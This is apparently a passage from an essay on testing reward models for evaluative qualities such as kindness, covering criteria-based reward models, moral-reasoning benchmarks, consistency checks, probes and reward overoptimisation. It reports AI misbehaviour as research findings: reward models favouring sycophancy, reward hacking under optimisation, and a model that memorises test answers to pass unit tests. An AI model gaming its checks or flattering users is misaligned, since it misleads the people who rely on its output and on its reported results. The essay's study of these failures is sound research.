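Meeting the criterion can even make a reply unkind. The user might add that forty people have told her this week how sorry they are, that she can't bear to hear it again, and that she only wants to know which papers to take to the registrar. Opening with condolences would then hurt her, even though it would acknowledge her loss. The developer could make an exception for users who ask for no condolences, but another user might not ask, even if she is relying on practical questions to stay composed. To cover her, the criterion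 would have to add "where this would be welcome", which is as evaluative as asking for "fitting" sympathy.

A criterion can have exceptions and still be useful if it is treated as one consideration to weigh, like Guarini's contributory standards. But acknowledging the loss sometimes counts against a reply, so no fixed weight for it is right for every user. The same is true of unrequested advice.

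### From a constitution to a score

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from written criteria. They started with the constitution Anthropic publishes to describe how its Claude models should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into 329 criteria, each with a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale and notes for the grader. One criterion concerns users who argue cleverly for breaking an absolute rule. A reply scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers and 2 if it treats the argument as possibly decisive.

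Each criterion covers a single behaviour, and a higher grade always means more of it. Harsh feedback and soft feedback have separate scales because a single scale from one to the other would have its best point in the middle, and no weight could reward that. To improve the criteria, the researchers had one language model grade the same replies repeatedly and had others rewrite the criteria it applied inconsistently. Using replies that people had already compared, they also checked that rewriting a criterion didn't reverse whether the preferred or the rejected replies got the higher average grade. This gave people's overall verdicts some influence on how the criteria were written.

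The experiments used 89 of the criteria, mostly ones on which the replies varied. A language model graded each reply on each criterion, and the reply's score was a weighted sum,

$$r = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_{89}\, g_{89},$$

where each *g* is a grade and each *w* a weight. To find the weights, the researchers gave the same language model the whole constitution and had it pick the best of several replies, then the best of the remainder, until it had ranked them all. They then fitted the weights that made these rankings most probable, much as developers fit Bradley–Terry scores. The overall verdict that criteria might have replaced therefore determines how much each criterion counts. Here the verdict came from an AI system, but human verdicts would have played the same part.

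The main benefit is that a person can read the weights. With Gemma 3 12B as the judge, the weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages it. In an ordinary reward model, this fault would be hidden among billions of numbers. Gaebler and colleagues could correct it by adding a penalty, and language models trained on the corrected reward became less sycophantic. Some sycophancy remained, which the researchers attribute partly to grading errors.

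They also raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered it on liberal ones. The trained models' answers moved to the right, even on topics absent from training. A separate language model judged the political lean, so this is some evidence that the criteria measure what their names suggest.

Written criteria can also limit what a reward model learns from bad labels. In one experiment, researchers corrupted labels for job recommendations so that a growing share favoured gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the language models trained with them. The criteria-based model changed little, because one of its criteria measured whether a recommendation depended on gender but none recorded which gender benefited. The same restriction would stop it from learning anything good that the criteria omit. For example, Reply A may be kind mainly because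 it treats tidying the flat as a way of staying near her father. If no criterion covers that, the model can't learn it even from perfect labels.

Most criteria of this sort are themselves evaluative. To make the trained models more helpful, the researchers increased the weight on four criteria, including "care grounded in the user's situation" and "brilliant-friend engagement". Applying these requires some understanding of care and friendship. The criteria split one large question about the reply into many smaller ones, which are easier to answer and to argue about. But anyone checking the grades still has to compare them with the judgement of people who understand what the criteria mean.

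### Marking essays on moral dilemmas

The benchmark MoReBench shows that having experts write the criteria doesn't solve this problem. Professional philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each of its moral dilemmas, and a language model decides whether an essay on the dilemma meets each one. Strong models' essays typically score between 60% and 75%. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that much of the shortfall comes from the test rather than from poor moral reasoning.

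Language models were first given the philosophers' task of writing criteria. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' essays covered 68% to 72%. So the models could name considerations they left out of their essays. But a list gets credit for every matching point and loses nothing for padding, so a high score is weak evidence that the writer knows which points matter. Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, covered 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, which suggests that the measure doesn't separate strong models from weak ones.

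Of the points that only one side listed, the models also contributed more than twice as many as the philosophers. About four-fifths of this surplus concerned how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or admitting uncertainty. The philosophers contributed slightly more points of their own about the consequences of an action than the models did. Zhu and Lazar accept that some people wouldn't count advice about reasoning as a moral consideration.

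The wording of the criteria mattered too. When a philosopher's criterion and a model's criterion made the same point, essays met the philosopher's version 81.4% of the time and the model's 89.4%. According to Zhu and Lazar, the philosophers' versions tended to include extra requirements, such as doing something "honestly" or finding an option that is "suitable and humane". Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 reword every criterion that broke MoReBench's rule that criteria should describe what most good answers would include, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This process altered 44% of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

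If an essay's score rises by 18 points when only the criteria are reworded, there is reason to be wary of both scores. Zhu and Lazar conclude, probably rightly, that the original criteria made models look worse than they are. But easier criteria also reveal less about which models are good at the task. After the rewording, the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 4B came within three points of the best model. It also beat the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 under both sets of criteria. Either the small model is better at thinking about moral dilemmas, or the criteria fail to measure something important. The obvious way to find out is to have competent judges read some of the essays and say which are better, but the criteria were meant to replace that kind of overall verdict.

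### Modelling the evaluation itself

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why such lists fall short. It argues that applying an evaluative concept often takes a procedure, and that treating the concept as an observable feature oversimplifies it. A reader judging whether a research paper is novel has to compare it with what the field already knows. An observer judging whether an action is helpful has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it, and a list of the action's own features leaves that person out.

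They suggest modelling human decisions in three stages, called Evaluate, Commensurate and Decide. For the grieving user, one evaluation procedure might predict how each reply would make her feel, while another works out what she has to do by tomorrow and how much each reply would help. Commensuration combines the results in a way that depends on the situation. It can also leave two replies unranked, so the model can represent Ruth Chang's hard choices. The last stage picks a reply using whatever ranking there is.

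Predicting how the user would take an expression of sympathy handles the condolences better than a fixed criterion does. The procedure is the same for everyone, but it gives one result for most users and the opposite result for the woman who has heard condolences forty times. Part of the procedure is also factual, so a developer can check whether a system identified the deadline correctly, or whether users who received a certain reply were comforted.

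The remaining part is evaluative. A flattering reply might comfort her more than an honest one, and no fact about her feelings settles which is kinder. Someone also has to judge whether the commensuration stage weighted gentleness and practical help correctly in her case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present the three stages as a description of how people decide, and they report no experiment with it. They suggest language models could supply approximate versions of the evaluative concepts, but a developer would then have to verify those versions.

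### Looking for contradictions

Some mistakes are detectable without an answer key. If a model gives opposite verdicts on two cases that are alike in every way that matters, at least one verdict is wrong, and a checker can know this without knowing which. This sets a minimum for the error rate. Say a checker takes 1,000 pairs of replies, each with a definite right answer, and rewords them without changing anything relevant. If a reward model reverses its ranking on 100 of the pairs, at least 100 of its 2,000 verdicts are wrong, or 5%. In general,

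$$\text{error rate} \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{reversal rate}.$$

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three fairly small open language models for moral consistency. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a dying woman with dementia asks every morning for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario they wrote nine questions, three in the style of each of three schools of ethics: deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (consequences) and virtue ethics (character). Each model answered all 36 questions.

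Gemini-based agents and human annotators then translated every answer into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for what is possible, necessary, permitted or obligatory. The researchers looked for conflicts between answers to questions that were about the same scenario and in the style of the same school. Their headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, comes from the deontological questions about the woman with dementia, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across the whole study, the tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%.

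Even 18% may be too high, because the questions within a group weren't equivalent. One describes lying to the mother as breaking a universal duty, and another describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above her welfare. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" means lying in the first and telling the truth in the second, so a consistent person could answer yes to one and no to the other.

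Some of the conflicts are also doubtful. In one answer, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the right choice depends on motives and consequences. In another, it wrote that the choice depends on long-term effects and on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. Nokhiz and colleagues treat these answers as inconsistent because the translated statements don't fully match, but most readers would find them compatible. So although the test needs no answer key, people must still judge which questions are equivalent and which answers conflict, and both judgments can be hard in ethics.

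Developers can choose cases where these judgements are easy. They could change the dead man's name throughout the prompt and both replies, then check whether the reward model still ranks the replies in the same order. Gaebler and colleagues used another easy case to test for sycophancy. They asked a language model to rate the same poem out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The average gap between the two ratings measures how much the user's stated opinion sways the model, and nobody has to know how good the poem is.

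### Why a consistent scorer can be consistently wrong

A model that gave every poem three out of five would have no gap, so it would pass the sycophancy test even though its scores would not distinguish good poems from bad ones.

Invariance tests, which check that a score stays the same when nothing relevant changes, have a more general weakness. Take a reward model that scores kindness perfectly, and let *r* be its score. Now build another model whose score is −*r*, so that it always prefers the crueller reply. If two versions of a reply get the same score from the first model, they also get the same score from the reversed one:

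$$r(y) = r(y') \quad \Longrightarrow \quad -r(y) = -r(y').$$

The cruel model passes every invariance test that the kind model passes. Other consistency tests can be even less demanding. A scalar reward model passes any test for cycles, however bad its values are, because single scores can't form a cycle.

One clear case is enough to rule out the reversed model, since everyone knows that mocking the bereaved is unkind. Other incorrect models are harder to rule out. For example, a model that scores gentleness instead of kindness will pass the name-change test and rank mockery last, so a checker still needs judged cases in which the gentler reply isn't the kinder one.

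Consistency tests are more useful when combined with such cases. If competent judges agree that the blunt reply about the deadline is kinder than the soothing one, the checker can change the names, the city and the wording, and the verdict carries over to every version. A hundred judged pairs with ten versions each make a thousand test items from only a hundred judgements. These items show whether the reward model has learned something general about the cases or only memorised a few phrases, but they don't add any new kinds of case.

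### Scoring every one-word answer

Inspection can start with a model's scores. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every single-token answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, then read the rankings. Because they scored every such answer rather than a sample, no odd result could be left out. The method needed no new verdicts, although someone had to read the rankings and recognise what was wrong with them.

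Two models from the same developer differed in what they scored highest and lowest. The one built on Gemma gave some of its highest scores to forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and to "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Its lowest scores went mostly to slurs, profanities and words for violence. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness had the stronger effect on the Gemma model and training for helpfulness had the stronger effect on the Llama model. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

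To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or ideas and choose which they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices about some 7,500 items. The researchers measured the similarity of two rankings with Kendall's τ, which takes a pair of items at random and subtracts the chance that the rankings disagree about it from the chance that they agree. Leaving ties aside, the chance of agreement is therefore

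$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

The average τ between a model and the human ranking was 0.29, which means they agreed on about 65% of pairs. Between two models, the average was 0.55, or agreement on about 78% of pairs. The models' rankings were therefore closer to each other than to the visitors' ranking, but two models still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs on average.

Some of the gap between the models' rankings and the visitors' comes from how the visitors were surveyed. They saw pictures, weren't a representative sample, and were asked "Which do you rank higher?" rather than which thing is the greatest. The visitors ranked the universe first, while the models ranked it 320th on average, and neither answer is clearly a mistake. The difference is harder to justify for "Black people", which the visitors ranked around 200th and the models ranked around 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues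 think this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness, because words for minorities appear so often in the replies that annotators reject.

The researchers also found that common words tended to get higher scores, and in half the models this held even after they controlled for how positive each word was. How often people use a word has nothing to do with how great the thing it names is, so this bias looks like a leftover from training to predict text. The language model from which a reward model was built also influenced how it ranked words, even after the researchers controlled for leaderboard position.

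One-word answers to a strange question are very different from a reply to someone in mourning. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues searched automatically for extreme scores instead of using an exhaustive list. One of the highest-scoring answers they found to "What is the best thing ever?" begins "Ultimate answer & undervalued". A reader can immediately see that this answer is poor, so checking extreme scores is an efficient way to look for faults in a reward model.

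### Finding a value inside a network

A probe looks past the score at the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes on the way to an answer. Developers build a simple probe from labelled examples. They run the network on some good cases and some bad ones, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

$$v = \text{average}(h_{\text{good}}) - \text{average}(h_{\text{bad}})$$

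Here *h* stands for the activations on one example. The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of activations. The score for a new sentence is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in *v*. A high score means the sentence lies towards the good end.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, used probes to test whether language models distinguish different kinds of goodness. They built a moral direction from 48 admirable actions and 48 terrible ones, a grammatical direction from correct and incorrect sentences, and an economic direction from expensive and cheap objects. They also wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with progressively more grammatical mistakes. People who rated these sentences easily separated the two qualities, with a correlation of only 0.05 between their moral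 and grammatical ratings.

In many open models it was much higher, reaching 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. Moral content affected that model's grammar ratings, but grammar hardly affected its moral ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in villages. In some larger commercial models, including GPT-5.4 nano, moral content did not affect grammar ratings in this way.

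Cho and colleagues report a similar effect on prices, which also appeared in commercial models. They mentioned an object in each scene, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and found that models rated economic value lower when the scene was immoral. This result is less convincing because the models had to rate the sentence's economic value, which could mean the value of everything in the scene, and because the researchers compared the models' answers with shop prices instead of asking people the same question.

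To find out whether the moral direction caused the errors, they interfered with it while the models were answering. They calculated how far the activations pointed along the direction and subtracted twice that amount, which reverses the moral content and leaves the rest alone:

$$h' = h - 2\,(h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is *v* scaled to length 1. Subtracting the amount only once, which would have removed the content, didn't work reliably, and the researchers don't know why. With the moral direction reversed, Qwen's grammar ratings came closer to people's, and the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Its ratings of the sizes of animals stayed the same, so the intervention hadn't just scrambled the network. Moral content had evidently been interfering with the other judgements.

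These were language models, but developers build reward models from language models, and Cho and colleagues found the same overlap before and after the models were trained as assistants. A reward model for fiction could therefore give a well-written story a lower score because its characters behave badly. A developer could test for this by comparing the scores of stories that are similar in quality but differ in moral content.

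### What a probe inherits from its labels

A probe for kindness would need examples that somebody had already labelled as kind or unkind, and it would reproduce their faults. Imagine that the activations contain one number for kindness and one for gentleness. If every kind example in the labelled set scores 1 on both and every unkind example scores 0 on both, the subtraction gives

$$v = (1, 1) - (0, 0) = (1, 1).$$

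A blunt but kind reply has activations of (1, 0), and a gentle but unkind one has (0, 1). The probe gives both a score of 1, so its output doesn't distinguish them, even though the network represents the difference. The developer would need correctly labeled examples of replies that are kind or gentle but not both, and annotators are most likely to mislabel these cases.

Extreme examples are easier to label, but a direction that separates them might have little to do with subtler differences, such as the difference between two decent letters of condolence. Two of the actions that Cho and colleagues used were smuggling water into a war zone and setting off a nuclear bomb to cause a tsunami, and nobody will dispute that the first is better. The researchers also compared their moral direction with people's ratings of 464 other moral scenarios and found that the two were correlated, but they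 needed those ratings to make the check.

Probes don't depend on judgements about the value itself when they look for something easier to identify. Cho and colleagues could recognise the errors about grammar because they had put the mistakes into the sentences themselves, and they relied only on easy moral judgements. A developer could go further and build a direction for length, or for bullet points, from labels that a program can supply. Reversing that direction in a reward model for kindness, while leaving the replies unchanged, would show how much the model's rankings depend on the cue. This test requires no judgement about kindness, but it can only find cues that somebody thought to look for.

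## Whether a test result survives optimisation

A developer draws 300 of a chatbot's replies at random, scores them with a reward model and asks careful judges to look for gross errors, such as a cruel reply with a top score. They find none. If 1% of the replies had errors like this, a clean sample would be unlikely:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. If the judges had found three errors, that bound would be about 2.6%. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) proves the general rule that ln(1/ν)/δ clean cases are enough to bound the error rate by δ, with a risk ν of being misled. The number of cases needed doesn't depend on how many replies are possible.

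The calculation is useful only for rare errors. Reward models and people disagree on at least a fifth of ordinary pairs, so 300 cases in a row without a disagreement is unlikely.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also rely on what they call the Human Validator Assumption, that a person who looks at a case can tell whether it is acceptable. They imagine a chatbot that learns to make people happy by slowly making them less intelligent. Someone checking the conversations might notice nothing wrong. If judges notice only half of the errors, 300 cases in which they find none put the total error rate below 2% instead of 1%.

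The other condition is that the tested replies come from the same source as the replies users will see. Optimisation breaks this condition because its purpose is to change which replies users see.

### The best of a hundred replies

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are overrated, with scores above those of all the correctly scored replies. If the chatbot writes one reply, the user gets an overrated one 1% of the time. If it writes 100 and shows the one with the top score, the user gets an overrated reply whenever the hundred include at least one:

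$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Suppose a test correctly finds that a reward model overrates 1% of replies, each by enough to outscore every other reply. If the highest-scoring of ten replies is selected, the chance that it is an overrated one is about 10%, and with a thousand replies it is almost 100%. The test measured the error rate before selection. Underrated replies do much less damage, because selection discards them, but an ordinary agreement rate counts both kinds of error equally.

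A low enough error rate limits the harm from best-of-N selection, which can make a reply at most N times as likely as it was before. If one reply in 10,000 is overrated, best-of-100 shows an overrated reply at most 1% of the time. But to establish a rate that low, the developer would need to check about 30,000 replies without finding an overrated one. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. It can turn a reply that the original model would write once in a billion attempts into one that the trained model writes every day, and no test of practical size before training would have included that reply.

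Judging the selected replies themselves takes much less work. If the developer runs best-of-100 on 300 random prompts and judges find nothing wrong with the selected replies, the 1% limit applies to what users see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use their theorem this way, since their samples come from the trained system. The limit no longer applies once the developer raises N, trains the model further or gets a different mix of users.

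### Quality falls while the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the large model's score rose for a while and then fell.

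To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of replies have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-N it is approximately

$$KL = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which gives 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. If *d* is the square root of this number, the true score under best-of-N followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the damage builds up. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. It returns to zero at twice that distance, where the selected replies are no better than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning results fit a slightly different formula but showed the same rise and fall.

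Random noise in the scores wouldn't be enough to explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that scores two points above average is then expected to be only one point better than average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but higher-scoring replies are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may go on favouring length after it has stopped helping. Similarly, an extra phrase of sympathy might improve most condolences, and a model optimised for such phrases might go on adding them until the message contained little else and was no longer useful.

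Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, but a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not. The penalty didn't improve the true score at a given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Such a penalty also limits only an average. Under a KL limit of 5, about the distance of best-of-400, replies that the starting model writes once in a billion attempts could still make up 27% of the trained model's output.

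The difficulty is probably greater for kindness than in the experiment. The large reward model's scores were correct by definition, whereas annotators can prefer the worse reply, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They also used GPT-3 models, which they thought were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that their formulas may fail for more capable systems.

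### How much optimisation the data can support

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by a threshold beyond which true reward falls while the learned score keeps rising. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N with the ideal N can be as good as any method if the starting model is likely enough to produce good replies, but that a large N leads to reward hacking. It also offers a more cautious selection method that doesn't get worse as N grows. A developer who stays with best-of-N has to find the right N, and can't use the learned score to do so because it rises on both sides of the threshold.

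Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the spread of quality among replies, *K* is the limit on KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is fairly simple. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different replies, and the best of *n* random draws from a normal distribution beats the average by only about σ√(2 ln *n*). Returns on data therefore diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln *M*) by just 40%.

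They tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and training much smaller reward models on its choices. For each amount of data, they found the level of optimisation that gave the highest true score on new prompts. The formula √(ln *M*) accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. Plain ln *M* fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest model when the labels were noisy. But the experiment clearly ruled out growth in proportion to *M* or to its square root.

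The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. It assumes that the qualities of different replies are unrelated, like the entries on the coin-toss list, so that judging some replies reveals nothing about the others. Because the test prompts and replies were new, the reward models should have gained nothing under that assumption. They did gain, so they had learned something general. The theorem's limit also need not hold for a reward model that had learned kindness. The slow growth was measured in a few reward models of up to four billion parameters, and Aouad and colleagues have yet to test it with human judges.

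### Seventeen reward models put to use

Malik and colleagues checked whether scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict what happens after optimisation. They used 17 reward models to train the same language model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Average after training |
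|---|---|---|
| Nine decent ones, matched to the language model | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones, also matched | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Five with a different base model or different training prompts | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 |

Among the nine decent models, the benchmark score made almost no difference. The one that scored 49.8 produced a slightly better language model than the one that scored 68.5. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all, 72.6, produced hardly any improvement. Its developers had built it on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3, so even a small mismatch can apparently cancel a large benchmark advantage.

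In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen replies when Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 replies to each prompt. The mismatched model that had done badly in reinforcement learning was the best of the 17 at choosing replies. Choosing among 16 replies is mild optimisation, and it closely resembles the benchmark, in which the reward model picks the best of four. A good benchmark score is therefore useful evidence about a reward model that will only select replies, but for reinforcement learning it mostly rules out the worst candidates.

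A version of Tulu 3 trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, averaged 60.3, so the nine models may also have had similar results because they all reached the most that this language model could gain on these tests. Malik and colleagues also report only the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so if a language model improved and then got worse, the table shows it at its peak. They could find the peak because they had outside tests. Most of the tests in their best-of-N experiment, for example, were on subjects like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. A developer training for kindness has no such test to help her decide when to stop.

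In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) claim a closer link between a benchmark and later results. They took questions from users who had stated what they wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one reply that met the user's criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 on those criteria and the second about 1.5. The best reward model, which saw only the question and the replies, picked the reply that met the criteria 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject.

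A reward model could beat chance on this test without knowing anything about the user, because the rejected replies were also somewhat worse overall. Annotators rated their helpfulness between 4.3 and 4.6, compared with 4.9 or more for the chosen replies. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts performance in both best-of-N and reinforcement learning better than earlier benchmarks. Some of that advantage comes from the design, since they judged the final replies by the same personal criteria they had used to write the test. This design is sensible if someone's criteria express what she wants, but for kindness it leaves open whether the criteria capture kindness at all.

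### Two impossibility arguments

If experiments can't settle how a reward model will behave after optimisation, one might hope for a proof. Two papers argue that no complete solution exists. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can completely specify harm. The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If one reply in five is harmful, the entropy is 0.72 bits per reply. The mutual information between harm and a specification is the amount by which knowing the specification's verdicts reduces that uncertainty. Young's theorem is that whenever harm is external to the specification,

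$$I(O; I) < H(O),$$

where *H*(*O*) is the entropy of true harm and *I*(*O*; *I*) is the mutual information. Some uncertainty therefore always remains.

Young's proof assumes what the theorem was supposed to establish. Young infers that harm contains information the specification lacks from the premise that harm is external. But whether a list is sorted doesn't depend on anyone's specification either, and a one-line definition captures it completely. Young also argues that a word with several possible meanings has positive entropy and therefore can't be fully specified. But a coin toss has one bit of entropy, and anyone who looks at the coin has all of that information. The theorem also can't hold for every domain, because in a domain of two replies, somebody who knew which was harmful could write it down.

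Young concedes that one could challenge the assumptions about external reference. Even if the theorem were true, it would show only that the gap is above zero, and a specification that was wrong about one reply in a million would meet that condition.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, has a better argument for a narrower conclusion, which is that no procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Aligned here means meeting some formally defined standard over all possible inputs. A procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some power of the system's size. Agarwal gives two separate reasons for the conclusion.

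The first obstacle is computational. For ordinary feedforward networks, checking even simple properties exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for every network unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. For systems that can run any program, the problem is undecidable, so no method works for every system, however long it runs. Agarwal notes that deployed language models fall outside this case because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. The NP-hardness result does apply to them, but it describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular reward model is impossible to check.

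The second reason is that a tractable procedure can try only a limited number of inputs. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if that number is above some threshold. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those numbers, so a tester who tries no input there can't tell them apart. But a procedure that reads the system's weights can look up the threshold, so the argument applies only to testing from the outside.

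It also assumes that for every finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned one give the same outputs for the whole set. This can't be strictly true of a reward model with a maximum input length, because the set of all its possible inputs is finite. In practice, however, that set is far too large to test.

Agarwal accepts that weaker guarantees are possible. In one experiment, a sound and fast method certified a tiny network, with 32 hidden units, on up to 49% of the region where it was meant to be safe, but was inconclusive for 64% or more. Samples can also provide statistical evidence if the developer accepts some risk of error. So neither paper rules out good evidence short of proof, and verifying a reward model for kindness requires only that kind of evidence.

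### Rechecking without a specification

Optimisation can also cause problems when a specification exists. A language model rewarded for passing unit tests may write a sorting function that recognises the test lists and returns memorised answers. Because the definition of "sorted" hasn't changed, the developer can have a program generate 10,000 new lists, run the function on each and check every result. She can repeat this after each round of training with very little computation, and a function that only returns memorised answers will fail.

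With kind replies, each round requires new human judgements, because the old ones are about replies that the model no longer writes. Developers do sometimes collect fresh comparisons during training and use them to build a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit under simplifying assumptions. Splitting the same total amount of optimisation into *k* rounds raises the final true score by

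$$\beta d \ln k,$$

so going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen. They present this as a rough calculation that can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds. It also takes for granted that the new labels are correct.

That assumption is least safe for optimised replies. The reward model learned from annotators, so it will tend to give low scores to faults that annotators notice and high scores to faults that they like. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's condolences are rude and 0.5% are effusive and hollow. The annotators always reject the rude ones but prefer the hollow ones to everything else, and the reward model learns both habits perfectly. Best-of-100 then removes practically all the rudeness. But it shows a hollow reply whenever the hundred include one, which happens

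$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

of the time. If the developer asks the same annotators to judge 300 of the selected replies, they will find nothing wrong. By the usual calculation, the error rate is below 1%. In fact it is 39%, and the users were better off before the optimisation, when only 2.5% of replies were bad.

Horse classifiers have a version of this problem. If someone searched for the image that a classifier scores as most horse-like, the result might not look like a horse. People would see that at once, since the features that cause a mistakenly high score usually don't mislead them. The hollow condolence is harder to catch because annotators like it for the same reason that the reward model scores it highly.
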